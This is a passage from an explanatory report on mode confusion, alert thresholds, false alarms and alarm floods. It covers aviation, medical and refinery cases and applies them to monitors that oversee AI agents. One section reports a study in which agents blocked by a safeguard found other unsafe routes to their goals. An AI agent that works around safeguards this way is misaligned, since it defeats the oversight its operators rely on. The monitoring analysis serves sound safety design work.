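This is probably the best argument for automating the search. Each repair looked sensible, and two careful people working by hand did not report the side effect of theirs, though they warned that the repair might conflict with the design's other goals. Test pilots in a simulator can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences, whereas the program tries them all, though with a much cruder model of the pilot.

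Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether the capture is armed. He added a light that showed whether it was armed and had the pilot read it before every action. The pilot's belief then matched the autopilot's state after every action. But this result depends on the pilot always looking at the light and understanding it. The pilots in the 747-400 experiment often neither looked at their mode labels nor understood them, so a display that passes the formal check can still fail with real people.

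Degani and Heymann (2002), in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, developed a similar method that treats the display as a separate part of the comparison. They ask whether the display and the training material give the operator enough information to predict what the machine will do. Their case study also involved a commercial aircraft's autopilot levelling off. If the pilot changed the target altitude after the levelling-off had begun, the pilot could not tell from the display whether the aircraft would go to the new altitude or keep climbing. Better memory would not have helped, because two situations that looked the same to the pilot led to different results.

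*Modeling the Human in Human Factors* (Rushby, 2001) reports that Rushby and his colleagues reproduced known automation surprises on the A320 and the Boeing 737 as well as the MD-88. These successes are encouraging, but the researchers knew what they were looking for when they built the models. Rushby also said he had no idea whether his MD-88 model accurately represented the real autopilot. He saw predicting unknown flaws during design as the next step.

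### Two infusion pumps from different manufacturers

An infusion pump delivers fluid or medicine into a patient's vein at a set rate. In *Reusing models and properties in the analysis of similar interactive devices*, Harrison, Campos and Masci compared two pumps, the Alaris GP and the B. Braun Infusomat Space. They built models of both from manuals, simulators and some access to the pumps themselves. They then checked both pumps against a common list of expectations rather than a complete account of what an operator believes. One expectation was that the display always makes clear whether the pump is infusing or on hold.

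The B. Braun pump met that expectation. On the Alaris pump, the top line of the display could be the same in both states, for example while a nurse was changing the volume to be infused. The Alaris pump also had a key that usually meant "quit" but in some situations meant "back" or "ok". The B. Braun pump did better on most of these checks, partly because it let nurses adjust fewer settings during an infusion.

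Harrison and colleagues were careful not to call the Alaris pump less safe, because a nurse might, for example, hear that it is running. The search finds situations that could mislead an operator, but it can't show how often they occur or how much harm they would do. The comparison did not include an experiment with nurses, so it is unclear whether the ambiguities cause errors in practice.

Two manufacturers could also follow the same specification faithfully and still build systems that behave differently, if it is ambiguous. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) examined the specification of a system that a driver operates. They found 23 transitions for which it did not determine a single outcome, and traced these to three major ambiguities. They also found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules about how clearly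 the interface shows the driver what the system is doing.

### Whose belief should the designer check?

The method's weakest part is the operator's belief, because the designer has to guess it. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) still describes extracting an accurate mental model from an operator as a challenge. Operators also differ, as the pilots Mauro and colleagues questioned did, so no single belief could represent them all.

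Rushby argues that designers can often check a system without knowing what any particular operator believes about it. He thinks most reported surprises come from designs so poor that no plausible set of beliefs would fit them. He proposes starting with the beliefs an operator would get from the manual, then simplifying them as experience would. According to work by Denis Javaux that he cites, people forget transitions they rarely meet and merge similar rules. If the simplified beliefs no longer match the system, the designer should change the system.

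This argument works well for the MD-88, where almost any simple belief would have failed. It is less convincing for product B, because a clear manual could explain the ten-minute restart, and an operator who remembered it would not be surprised. Whether B causes errors depends on who uses it and what else they use. Someone who uses both products may well merge the two PAUSE rules into one. B's developer would think of testing that belief only if they knew about product A, so checking a product only against its own manual will miss errors of this kind.

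### Too many states

The number of states grows very quickly. Thirty on-off settings already allow more than a billion combinations. Rushby considered tens of millions of states routine in 2002, and symbolic methods, which handle large sets of states at once, could often cover far more. Even so, real devices have been difficult to check. Harrison and colleagues had to shrink the range of numbers a nurse could enter, and the checks on the Alaris model still took about four hours on a laptop. Bolton and Bass (2010) report in *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model* that they also had to simplify their model of another infusion pump because the full version was too large for the software.

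Designers therefore leave things out of their models, sometimes harmlessly. Rushby's model allowed the aircraft to reach its target altitude before coming near it, which cannot happen, but a system that always matches the operator's belief under such loose rules will also match it under stricter ones. Other omissions can hide the problem. If the model of product B left out the timer, the search would never find the restart. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined the search with simulation to get the advantages of both.

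If the products on an operator's desk don't affect one another, a designer can check each one separately against what the operator believes about it, so having several need not make the checking much harder.

### What the method can check in an AI agent

This method suits some parts of an AI agent as well as it suits an autopilot. An agent's permission states, such as whether it must ask before it acts, form a short list with definite rules. Ines believed that an agent in review mode stays there until she changes it. Checking this belief against her three agents would show that it holds for the invoice agent but fails for the other two after just two events, choosing review mode and restarting. Someone could have found her Monday morning problem by doing this check by hand.

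However, the designer has no complete list of the agent's choices within a mode, and so cannot search them all. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) add in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, that a language model generates its plans partly at random.

*SoK* (2025) also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will always stay within a fixed set of permissions. The proof uses an agent that runs another program and takes a forbidden action only if that program stops. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent was safe could also tell whether any program ever stops, which mathematicians have known since the 1930s to be impossible. The result does not rule out proving that a particular agent stays within its permissions, or using separate software to block forbidden actions when an agent attempts them.

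*FAVA* (2026) describes a system of this second kind. A language model translates the task into a structured set of permissions. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, then does the checking without relying on the model's judgement. The translation is a likely weak point. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only about 25 to 34 percent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. FAVA uses a different formal structure, so its error rate could be quite different.

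A safeguard that correctly blocks unsafe actions may still leave the operator a lot to do. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a safeguard blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A formal check could establish that Ines's stock agent never orders without her approval, but she would still have to judge each order herself.

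## False alarms, misses and how operators respond to alerts

Operators of AI agents rely on alerts to identify the actions that need their attention. How they should respond to an alert depends on how often such alerts are right. That rate can differ widely between two systems whose alerts look the same, and the difference may come from a single setting.

### How a threshold trades false alarms against misses

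A smoke detector sounds when the amount of smoke in the air passes a set threshold. Burnt toast can make more smoke than the first minutes of a smouldering sofa, so no threshold catches every fire without sometimes sounding for toast. A lower threshold misses fewer fires but causes more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse.

An alert system's hit rate is the share of real problems that set off an alert, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that do. The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false, which can be much higher.

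A better sensor can improve both rates at once. Researchers measure how well a system separates real problems from harmless events by its sensitivity, written *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A system that guesses has a *d′* of zero. In the standard model, moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves *d′* the same.

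### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose two developers each sell a monitor that checks an AI agent's actions and shows a red triangle when one looks wrong. The agent takes 1,000 actions in a shift, and 2 of them deviate from what the operator asked for. One developer chose a low threshold, which gives a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent. On average, the monitor catches 1.8 of the 2 deviations and flags about 20 of the 998 harmless actions. The operator sees about 22 red triangles, and only about 8 percent of them mark a real deviation.

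That percentage is the monitor's positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms) = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In the formula, *h* is the hit rate, *f* is the false alarm rate and *p* is the base rate, the share of all events that are real problems. The PPV is low here because harmless actions outnumber deviations by about 500 to one, so even a small false alarm rate produces many more false alarms than hits.

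The other developer chose a high threshold, which gives a hit rate of 60 percent and a false alarm rate of 0.2 percent. This monitor shows about 3 triangles a shift, and 38 percent of them mark real deviations. The table gives the averages for five shifts, which contain 10 real deviations.

| Over five shifts | Low-threshold monitor | High-threshold monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations caught | 9 | 6 |
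| Deviations missed | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 100 | 10 |
| All alerts | 109 | 16 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 38% |

The monitors are almost equally good at telling deviations from harmless actions, with a *d′* of 3.3 and 3.1, so they differ mainly in their thresholds. The appropriate response to a red triangle therefore depends on which monitor shows it. A quick look is probably enough at first if it comes from the low-threshold monitor, whereas a triangle from the high-threshold monitor may justify stopping the agent at once. The operator also has more reason to check on the agent when the high-threshold monitor shows no alert, because that monitor misses four deviations in ten.

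The better threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Over five shifts, the low-threshold monitor catches three more deviations but raises 90 more false alarms, so it is worth having if missing a deviation does more harm than 30 false alarms. That is easily true of a payment to a fraudster but probably not of a misspelt email. The calculation assumes that the operator checks every alert. If she checks only a random 60 percent of the low-threshold monitor's alerts, she finds 54 percent of the deviations, fewer than if she checked every alert from the high-threshold monitor.

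This becomes harder with several monitors. Five low-threshold monitors, each checking its own 1,000 actions, produce about 109 alerts in one shift, 9 of them real, which is as many as the table shows for five shifts. Even if the alerts are spread evenly over an eight-hour shift, one arrives about every four and a half minutes.

The PPV also depends on how common deviations are where the product is used. In an office where 20 actions in 1,000 are deviations, the low-threshold monitor's PPV would be 48 percent instead of 8. If half of all actions were deviations, it would be 98 percent. A developer can therefore measure a hit rate and a false alarm rate in tests and publish them, but can't know the PPV without the customer's base rate. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, notes that hazards are usually rare in the real world and that researchers make them more common in laboratory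 experiments. The alerts participants see in those experiments are therefore often more likely to be correct than the ones people get at work.

### Compliance and reliance

Alerts influence an operator in two ways. *Compliance* is acting when an alert occurs, and *reliance* is assuming that all is well when none does. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, suggested that these may be two separate kinds of trust. He had students do a detection task that resembled running a production plant, helped by a warning that was either on or off. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment.

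If operators used alerts ideally, their compliance would depend only on the PPV, and their reliance only on how often the absence of an alert is correct. False alarms would reduce compliance, and misses reliance. An operator of the low-threshold monitor would doubt each triangle but relax completely between them, because 99.98 percent of the actions the monitor does not flag are harmless.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a report that became a journal article in 2007, tested whether people behave like this. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect aid that spoke when the gauge went out of range. A third group's aid caught all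 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

False alarms reduced compliance. Students took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alert from the aid that gave false alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds for the perfect aid and 0.37 seconds for the aid that missed failures. Students without an aid took about 0.9 seconds, so the false-alarm aid made students slower than having no aid. Students with the false-alarm aid still agreed with 93 percent of its real alerts, apparently after checking the gauge, and with 35 percent of its false ones.

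Unexpectedly, false alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert. But even before any alert in a trial, they tracked worse than students with a perfect aid, which suggests that they were looking at the gauge anyway. Misses reduced reliance but not compliance.

The aid in this experiment was extreme, though, raising an alert in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The chance of a real failure was therefore only 56 percent after an alert, compared with 50 percent overall. Alerts also came in nine out of ten trials, so looking at the gauge early may have been sensible preparation. Dixon and colleagues considered that explanation but noted that these students ended up responding more slowly.

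Another possibility is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler designed an experiment to remove that difference in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012). Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. In the aided blocks, a cue before each image indicated whether the digit was present (red) or absent (green). The students learned after every answer whether they had been right, so misses and false alarms were equally visible.

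The asymmetry remained. Students followed the red cues to the same extent whether 75 or 95 percent of green cues were correct. But when the share of correct red cues fell from 95 to 75 percent, students stopped using the green cues, although 90 percent of green cues were correct in both conditions. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them stop trusting the absence of an alarm. Their students also trusted the cues too little overall, and even with the best cues they would have done better by following every one.

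Other research supports a clearer separation between compliance (acting on alerts) and reliance (trusting silence). In a meta-analysis, Schuler found that people were more likely to act on alerts without checking when the PPV was higher, and more likely to trust silence without checking when silence was more often right. In his own experiment with 125 participants, people adjusted the two behaviours independently. The distinction is useful, but researchers still disagree about how much false alarms reduce an operator's trust in silence.

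### When more false alarms helped

An experiment with student pilots, reported in Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), produced almost the opposite result to the gauge experiment. The pilots did a joystick task similar to flying while watching a small traffic display, on which a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. An alert warned them of aircraft that would come too close. Twelve pilots used an alert that made false alarms and misses equally often, and twelve others used one with a lower threshold, which made four false alarms for every miss.

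Pilots with the lower alert threshold did better than the other group. Their own *d′* for telling conflicts from harmless traffic was 3.38, against 1.89, and their joystick error was about 11 percent smaller. They responded roughly a second later in some conditions, which fits a loss of compliance, but the delay may have helped them judge the traffic more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe think the pilots could look away from the traffic display with more confidence because the alert missed so few conflicts, but they could not fully explain why detection improved so much. With 12 people in each group, some of the difference could be chance.

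Comparing the PPVs makes the two experiments easier to reconcile. About 70 percent of the lower-threshold alerts in the cockpit study were real, compared with 56 percent of the alerts from the aid with false alarms in the gauge study. The cockpit alert also stayed silent for about half of the harmless aircraft, so it narrowed down where the pilots had to look. The results support a fairly low threshold as long as the alerts remain informative, but not one at which only 8 percent of alerts are real, as in the example. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to systems where fewer than half of the alerts are real.

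### How reliable does an aid have to be?

Designers often use 70 percent as the reliability an aid must reach before it helps, where reliability is the share of all events the aid classifies correctly. The figure comes from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis of experiments. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe the method in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison as positive if the aid significantly improved performance, negative if it significantly worsened it and zero if there was no significant difference. They then fitted a straight line to these scores against the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77 percent.

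Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of each effect instead of a score for its significance. Across 34 comparisons from 12 studies, they found a similar crossing point of 65 percent, but with a much wider interval, from 39 to 72 percent. All the comparisons in which people did worse with an aid came from two studies by the same research group, one of them the gauge experiment. Without those two studies, the data would contain no crossing point. The studies show that more reliable aids help more, but they provide little evidence for the exact figure of 70 percent.

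Reliability is also misleading because it counts every time a monitor is correctly silent as a success. In the example with 1,000 actions, the low-threshold monitor classifies 98 percent of actions correctly and the high-threshold monitor 99.7 percent, but a useless monitor that never raised an alert would score 99.8 percent. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with a real tool that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Its reliability was comfortably high enough when they counted the aircraft pairs it correctly did not flag, but far too low when they left those pairs out.

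PPV avoids that problem, but it did not reliably predict performance in their analysis, possibly because the studies differed so much in other ways, such as whether people had a second task. A universal minimum PPV should therefore not replace "70 percent reliable". But a developer's claim that a monitor is 99 percent accurate is almost no help in judging whether its alerts deserve attention.

### Do false alarms make operators ignore real ones?

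People who hear many false alarms may stop responding to real ones, which researchers call the cry wolf effect. Air traffic control is a good place to look for this effect because controllers get many alerts that need no action. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that, for aircraft en route between airports, 62 percent of alerts about possible collisions and 91 percent of alerts about low altitude needed no action. The estimate is based partly on whether and when controllers responded, so it could include some alerts that they should have acted on.

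The system is working correctly when it issues many of these alerts. In *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021) distinguish a false alarm, where the system sounds although nothing has crossed its threshold, from a nuisance alarm, where it correctly applies its rule but nobody needs to act. For example, two aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways may briefly point at each other. The system predicts a collision from their current paths, but the controller knows that both are about to turn.

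Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, searched radar records from five facilities for a cry wolf effect, in which false alerts teach controllers to ignore the system. They classed 47 percent of 497 alerts about possible conflicts between aircraft as false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to real alerts, or more cases of aircraft coming too close together. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

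This evidence is important because it comes from professionals doing their real work. However, five facilities is a small sample for detecting a relationship, so the study could have missed a modest cry wolf effect. More importantly, controllers watch the traffic themselves, so they had often already seen what an alert was about and could judge it at a glance. The records show that such people can tolerate frequent false alerts, but not what would happen to someone who learns about a problem only from the alert.

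Experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), which Schuler describes, suggest that operators ignore far fewer alerts when they can check them against other information. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant with alerts whose PPV ranged from 10 to 90 percent. Those whose alerts had a low PPV ignored many of them when they could not check them, but far fewer when they could, even if checking took more effort. A heavier workload on a second task led them to ignore alerts again.

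The example's PPV of 8 percent is just below that range and well below the PPVs in the gauge, cockpit and radar studies. By analogy, an operator of AI agents should be fairly safe from the cry wolf effect if one click shows what the agent did and why the monitor flagged it, but at more risk if each check means reading a long record of the agent's steps while four other agents wait. Approval fatigue is a similar problem, except that the agent pauses until the operator answers.

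Distrust may also spread between systems. Ruskin and colleagues describe a series of experiments in which operators used up to eight aids, only one of which made errors, and quickly began to lose trust in the others too. Rice, a co-author of the handbook, took part in all of these experiments. The aids were parts of one larger system, so the effect could be weaker for products that carry different developers' names. If it holds across products, one developer's low alert threshold could make operators less responsive to other developers' alerts.

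False alarms could do more harm when different alerts share a signal. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of conflict alerts in West African upper airspace, warns that if frequent false conflict alerts sound the same as alerts for low altitude or restricted airspace, controllers might disregard all three. Requiring every developer to use the same red warning triangle could have a similar effect, unless the rule also sets how likely a problem must be before the triangle appears.

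### Alerts that state how likely they are

A developer can use both a low and a high threshold instead of choosing between them. A *likelihood alert* does this by having several levels, such as red for a probable problem and amber for a possible one. If a single monitor used both thresholds from the example, over five shifts it would show red for the 16 actions that pass the high threshold, 6 of them real deviations, and amber for the 93 that pass only the low one, 3 of them real. The operator could respond to red alerts at once and review amber ones when she had time, and she could still catch nine in ten deviations.

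Tests of likelihood alerts with people have given mixed results. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which the alerts helped people with the alerted task when their other task was difficult, and a 2002 study by St. John and Manes in which the alerts made a visual search more accurate. In the cockpit study, half of the sessions used a three-level alert, which had no general benefit. In the first experiment, it made the pilots' joystick control about 7 percent worse. With the lower threshold, pilots using the three-level alert detected conflicts less accurately when the joystick task was difficult.

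One reason may be that about half of the amber alerts in that study were real. Amber appeared when an aircraft would pass at three miles, which counted as a conflict, or at four, which didn't. A pilot could hardly put off an alert with even odds of a collision threat, and still had to judge the hardest cases without help. In the monitor example, only 3 percent of amber alerts are real, so an operator has a much better reason to wait. The cockpit result is therefore weak evidence against the monitor's version, though this difference doesn't show that the monitor's version would work.

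Developers can also differ in what their likelihood alerts mean. If amber means a 3 percent chance of a real problem in one product and 50 percent in another, an operator who has learned from the first product to leave amber alerts until the afternoon will make serious mistakes with the second. A common colour scale would need each colour to stand for the same probability in every product, and those probabilities depend on the base rate of real problems in each workplace. The employer would have to supply or measure that rate, for instance by recording how many alerts of each colour turned out to be real.

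Telling operators how likely an aid is to be right may help them adjust to it a little faster. Schuler compared people who knew this figure with people who had to learn it by using the aid, and the informed group changed its behaviour slightly faster. His participants got feedback after every trial, which made learning from experience unusually easy. An operator at work may not discover for weeks, if ever, that a monitor missed something. The monitor's error rates could also change whenever the developer updates its model, which would make what the operator had learned about its alerts out of date.

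## When alerts from separately designed systems occur together

Two alerting systems can each work well alone and still mislead an operator who uses both. They may give contradictory advice, or one system's alerts may drown out the other's. In an emergency, so many alerts may arrive at once that nobody can read them all. Developers will not find these problems by testing each product separately.

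### How two systems come to disagree

Engineers call a conflict between alerting systems *dissonance*. In the 2002 doctoral thesis *Modeling, analyzing, and mitigating dissonance between alerting systems*, Song uses the word for cases where information from different systems suggests different levels of threat or different actions. In *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. I. Modeling and analysis*, Song and Kuchar (2003) trace it mainly to differences in the rules the systems use to turn measurements into alerts and to sensor errors.

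Suppose a delivery van has a built-in collision warning, and the driver's employer adds a dashcam with its own. The built-in system warns when the vehicle ahead is less than 40 metres away. The dashcam warns when the van would reach that vehicle within four seconds at the current closing speed. Both rules are sensible, but the systems can warn at different times even if both sensors are perfect. If the van follows 30 metres behind a lorry at the same speed, the built-in system warns continuously while the dashcam doesn't warn at all, because the gap isn't shrinking. If the van approaches a stationary queue at 72 km/h (20 metres per second), the dashcam warns at 80 metres and the built-in system only at 40.

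Small sensor errors matter much less in this example. If both systems used the four-second rule, but one measured the gap as 2 metres too short and the other as 2 metres too long, they would disagree for only a fifth of a second on the way to the queue. A broken sensor, however, could make them disagree for the whole journey.

A driver who knows both rules can often make sense of the disagreement, but one who doesn't may wait for the systems to agree before braking. Whether that is dangerous depends on her speed. If she takes a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, she needs about 49 metres to stop from 72 km/h, so the built-in warning at 40 metres comes too late. Below about 64 km/h she would still stop in time, and the disagreement would do no harm.

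*Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. II. avoidance and mitigation* (Song and Kuchar, 2003) describes a systematic way to find the dangerous cases. The designer starts from the states that count as a disaster and works backwards to find every state of disagreement that could lead to one. The designer then changes an alert threshold or the way the operator controls the process. For the van at 72 km/h, raising the built-in threshold to 50 metres would be just enough. Teaching the driver to brake at whichever warning comes first would also work, including at higher speeds.

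Song applied the analysis to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a device on airliners that tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is close. Engineers had proposed another system, Airborne Conflict Management, which would also recommend manoeuvres. Song worked out the conditions those manoeuvres would have to meet to avoid conflicting with TCAS's advice as an encounter developed. Designers of the new system can meet these conditions only if they know the older system's rules. The analysis also can't predict what a crew will do if the two systems still give conflicting advice.

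### The Überlingen collision

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both while his colleague rested. TCAS first announces nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. The times below come from the German accident investigators' report, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

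| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew begins to descend; TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent |
| 21:34:58 | | Crew begins to descend |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
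| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed that TCAS and the controller were contradicting each other. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls pulled back for a moment, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed forward again. The controller also told them that the other aircraft was to their right, at two o'clock, when it was coming from the left. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

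The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed the same source. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed below it, having descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. Instead, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, and both aircraft descended. The Boeing's crew reported its TCAS descent to Zurich only 13 seconds before the collision.

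According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against the TCAS advisory. It also blamed the rules for using TCAS and the Swiss air traffic company, which had tolerated single staffing at night for years. International and national authorities, airlines and the manufacturer had published instructions that were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted ambiguous international rules differently. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a history of the accident on a company blog, recounts that the TCAS pilot's guide described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control. A crew could reasonably take that to mean that the controller's instructions had priority over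 TCAS advisories.

The investigators wanted every crew to follow a TCAS advisory at once. FlightGlobal quoted them as saying this could mean departing from a controller's instructions until the conflict was over. There may be no time to clarify those instructions with the controller. The rule has to apply to every crew because TCAS gives the two aircraft opposite instructions. If one crew obeys the controller instead, the other crew's correct response can put the aircraft on a collision course.

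Pilots don't always follow such a rule. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. According to an Aviation Herald item that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum, Swiss investigators found that one crew first followed TCAS, then switched to the controller's instructions.

### Alarms that make others inaudible

When hospital alarms sound together, an operator may not hear one of them because of *masking*, in which one sound makes another inaudible while both are playing. Most medical alarms are single tones or short melodies, which are especially easy to mask.

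*A Formal Approach to Discovering Simultaneous Additive Masking Between Auditory Medical Alarms*, by Hasanain, Boyd and colleagues, describes a 1993 study of 26 operating-room alarms and 23 intensive-care alarms at a Canadian teaching hospital. In that study, Momtahan and colleagues found 25 pairs in which one alarm completely masked the other. If the alarms in each pair came from the same kind of unit, that is about 4 percent of the 578 possible pairs. Momtahan and colleagues did not test three or more alarms at once, so they probably missed some cases. In 2008, Toor and colleagues found that low-priority sounds in an operating room could often mask higher-priority alarms. Masking therefore happens with real equipment, but one hospital's alarms from 1993 can't show how common it is today.

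A loud tone raises the volume that tones of similar pitch need in order to be heard. For a tone at the same pitch as the louder one, the formula in both versions of the prediction method puts the threshold at

threshold = *v* − (14.5 + *z*)

where *v* is the louder tone's volume in decibels and *z* is its pitch on the Bark scale, which runs from 1 to 24 and follows the way the inner ear separates pitches. A tone of 1,000 hertz is at about 8.5 on this scale. If it plays at 80 decibels, it hides any tone of the same pitch up to about 57 decibels. One step higher on the scale, at about 1,170 hertz, the threshold in the method's original version drops to about 53 decibels. An alarm of 55 decibels would therefore be inaudible at the first pitch and audible at the second.

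Alarms that sound together can mask another alarm more than their separate effects would suggest. Suppose two alarms can each hide a third alarm of up to 57 decibels. With the values Hasanain and colleagues use, the two together can hide one of up to about 66 decibels. A nurse could then hear a 60-decibel alarm over either of the others alone, but not over both at once.

Whether one alarm masks another also depends on timing, because alarm melodies have pauses. A listening test could easily miss the one overlap that makes an alarm inaudible. Hasanain, Boyd and Bolton, in *Using Model Checking to Detect Simultaneous Masking in Medical Alarms*, therefore adapted the kind of exhaustive search that Rushby used to compare an autopilot with a pilot's beliefs. An analyst lists the pitch, volume and length of every tone and the length of every pause. The program searches for any overlap, within a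 set number of steps, that makes an alarm inaudible. The original version compared alarms only in pairs, and the later one added their combined effect.

The method lets a hospital check a set of devices for masking before putting them in the same room, which no single manufacturer can do. It assumes normal hearing, and its accuracy depends on the volumes the analyst enters, which change with where a nurse stands. No one knows how many patients masking has harmed. The Joint Commission, a US body that accredits hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal, but investigators have no standard way to tell whether masking contributed.

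### Alarm floods and the Milford Haven explosion

An *alarm flood* is a period in which alerts arrive faster than an operator can handle them. It often begins with a single disturbance that upsets one part of a plant after another, and each part raises its own alarms.

Many alarms occurred together at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open, and liquid kept flowing into the vessel behind it. The liquid overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and broke a pipe. The escaping fuel exploded. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists the excessive number of alarms as a failing because it made the operators' response less effective. The control screens also lacked an overview of the process, and staff tried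 to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

The official investigation counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or about 25 a minute, for two operators. If the two together had needed ten seconds for each alarm, they could have dealt with six a minute, and about 210 would still have been waiting at the end. An important alarm that arrived five minutes into this period would have had 95 others ahead of it. Working in order, the operators would have reached it almost 16 minutes later, about ten minutes after the explosion.

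Many of these 275 alarms may have been correct, so better sensors or fewer false alarms would not necessarily have prevented the alarm flood. The operators needed to know which few alarms mattered and what connected them. Even then, the false reading from the valve would have made the cause hard to find.

### Ranking alerts and hiding them

A *priority rule* determines which alert gets the operator's attention first. Designers usually rank alerts by how serious the consequences could be and how soon the operator must act. A *suppression rule* hides an alert that would give the operator no new information, such as a low oil pressure alert for an engine the pilot has just shut down.

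Ranking helps only if few alerts get the top rank. If a quarter of the 275 alarms at Milford Haven had been marked urgent, dealing with those alone at ten seconds each would have taken the operators all of the last 11 minutes.

Suppressing alerts reduces their number but can hide a second fault. Suppose a plant has a rule that hides all pump alarms during a power cut, since every pump stops anyway. If a bearing also breaks in one pump, the operator will not find out until the power returns, and then only if the rule brings the alarm back. The rule works only if all the alarms have the same cause.

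The Boeing 737 MAX shows how hard it can be to write such rules even when one company designs the whole aircraft. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a sensor on the left side greatly overstated the angle at which the wing met the air. The false reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when this angle was too large. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes.

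The same reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Ethiopian crew got a general caution alert as well. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing tested pilots' responses to an MCAS failure in a simulator. Boeing moved the horizontal tail as MCAS would but did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots got none of the other alerts. Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise the problem at once and follow the procedure for an uncontrolled tail movement.

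Real crews did not respond that way. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the accident, a different crew had the same faulty reading and worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and the tail movement. They switched off the electric control of the tail, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again, then flew to their destination and landed. The crews on the accident flights responded in other ways.

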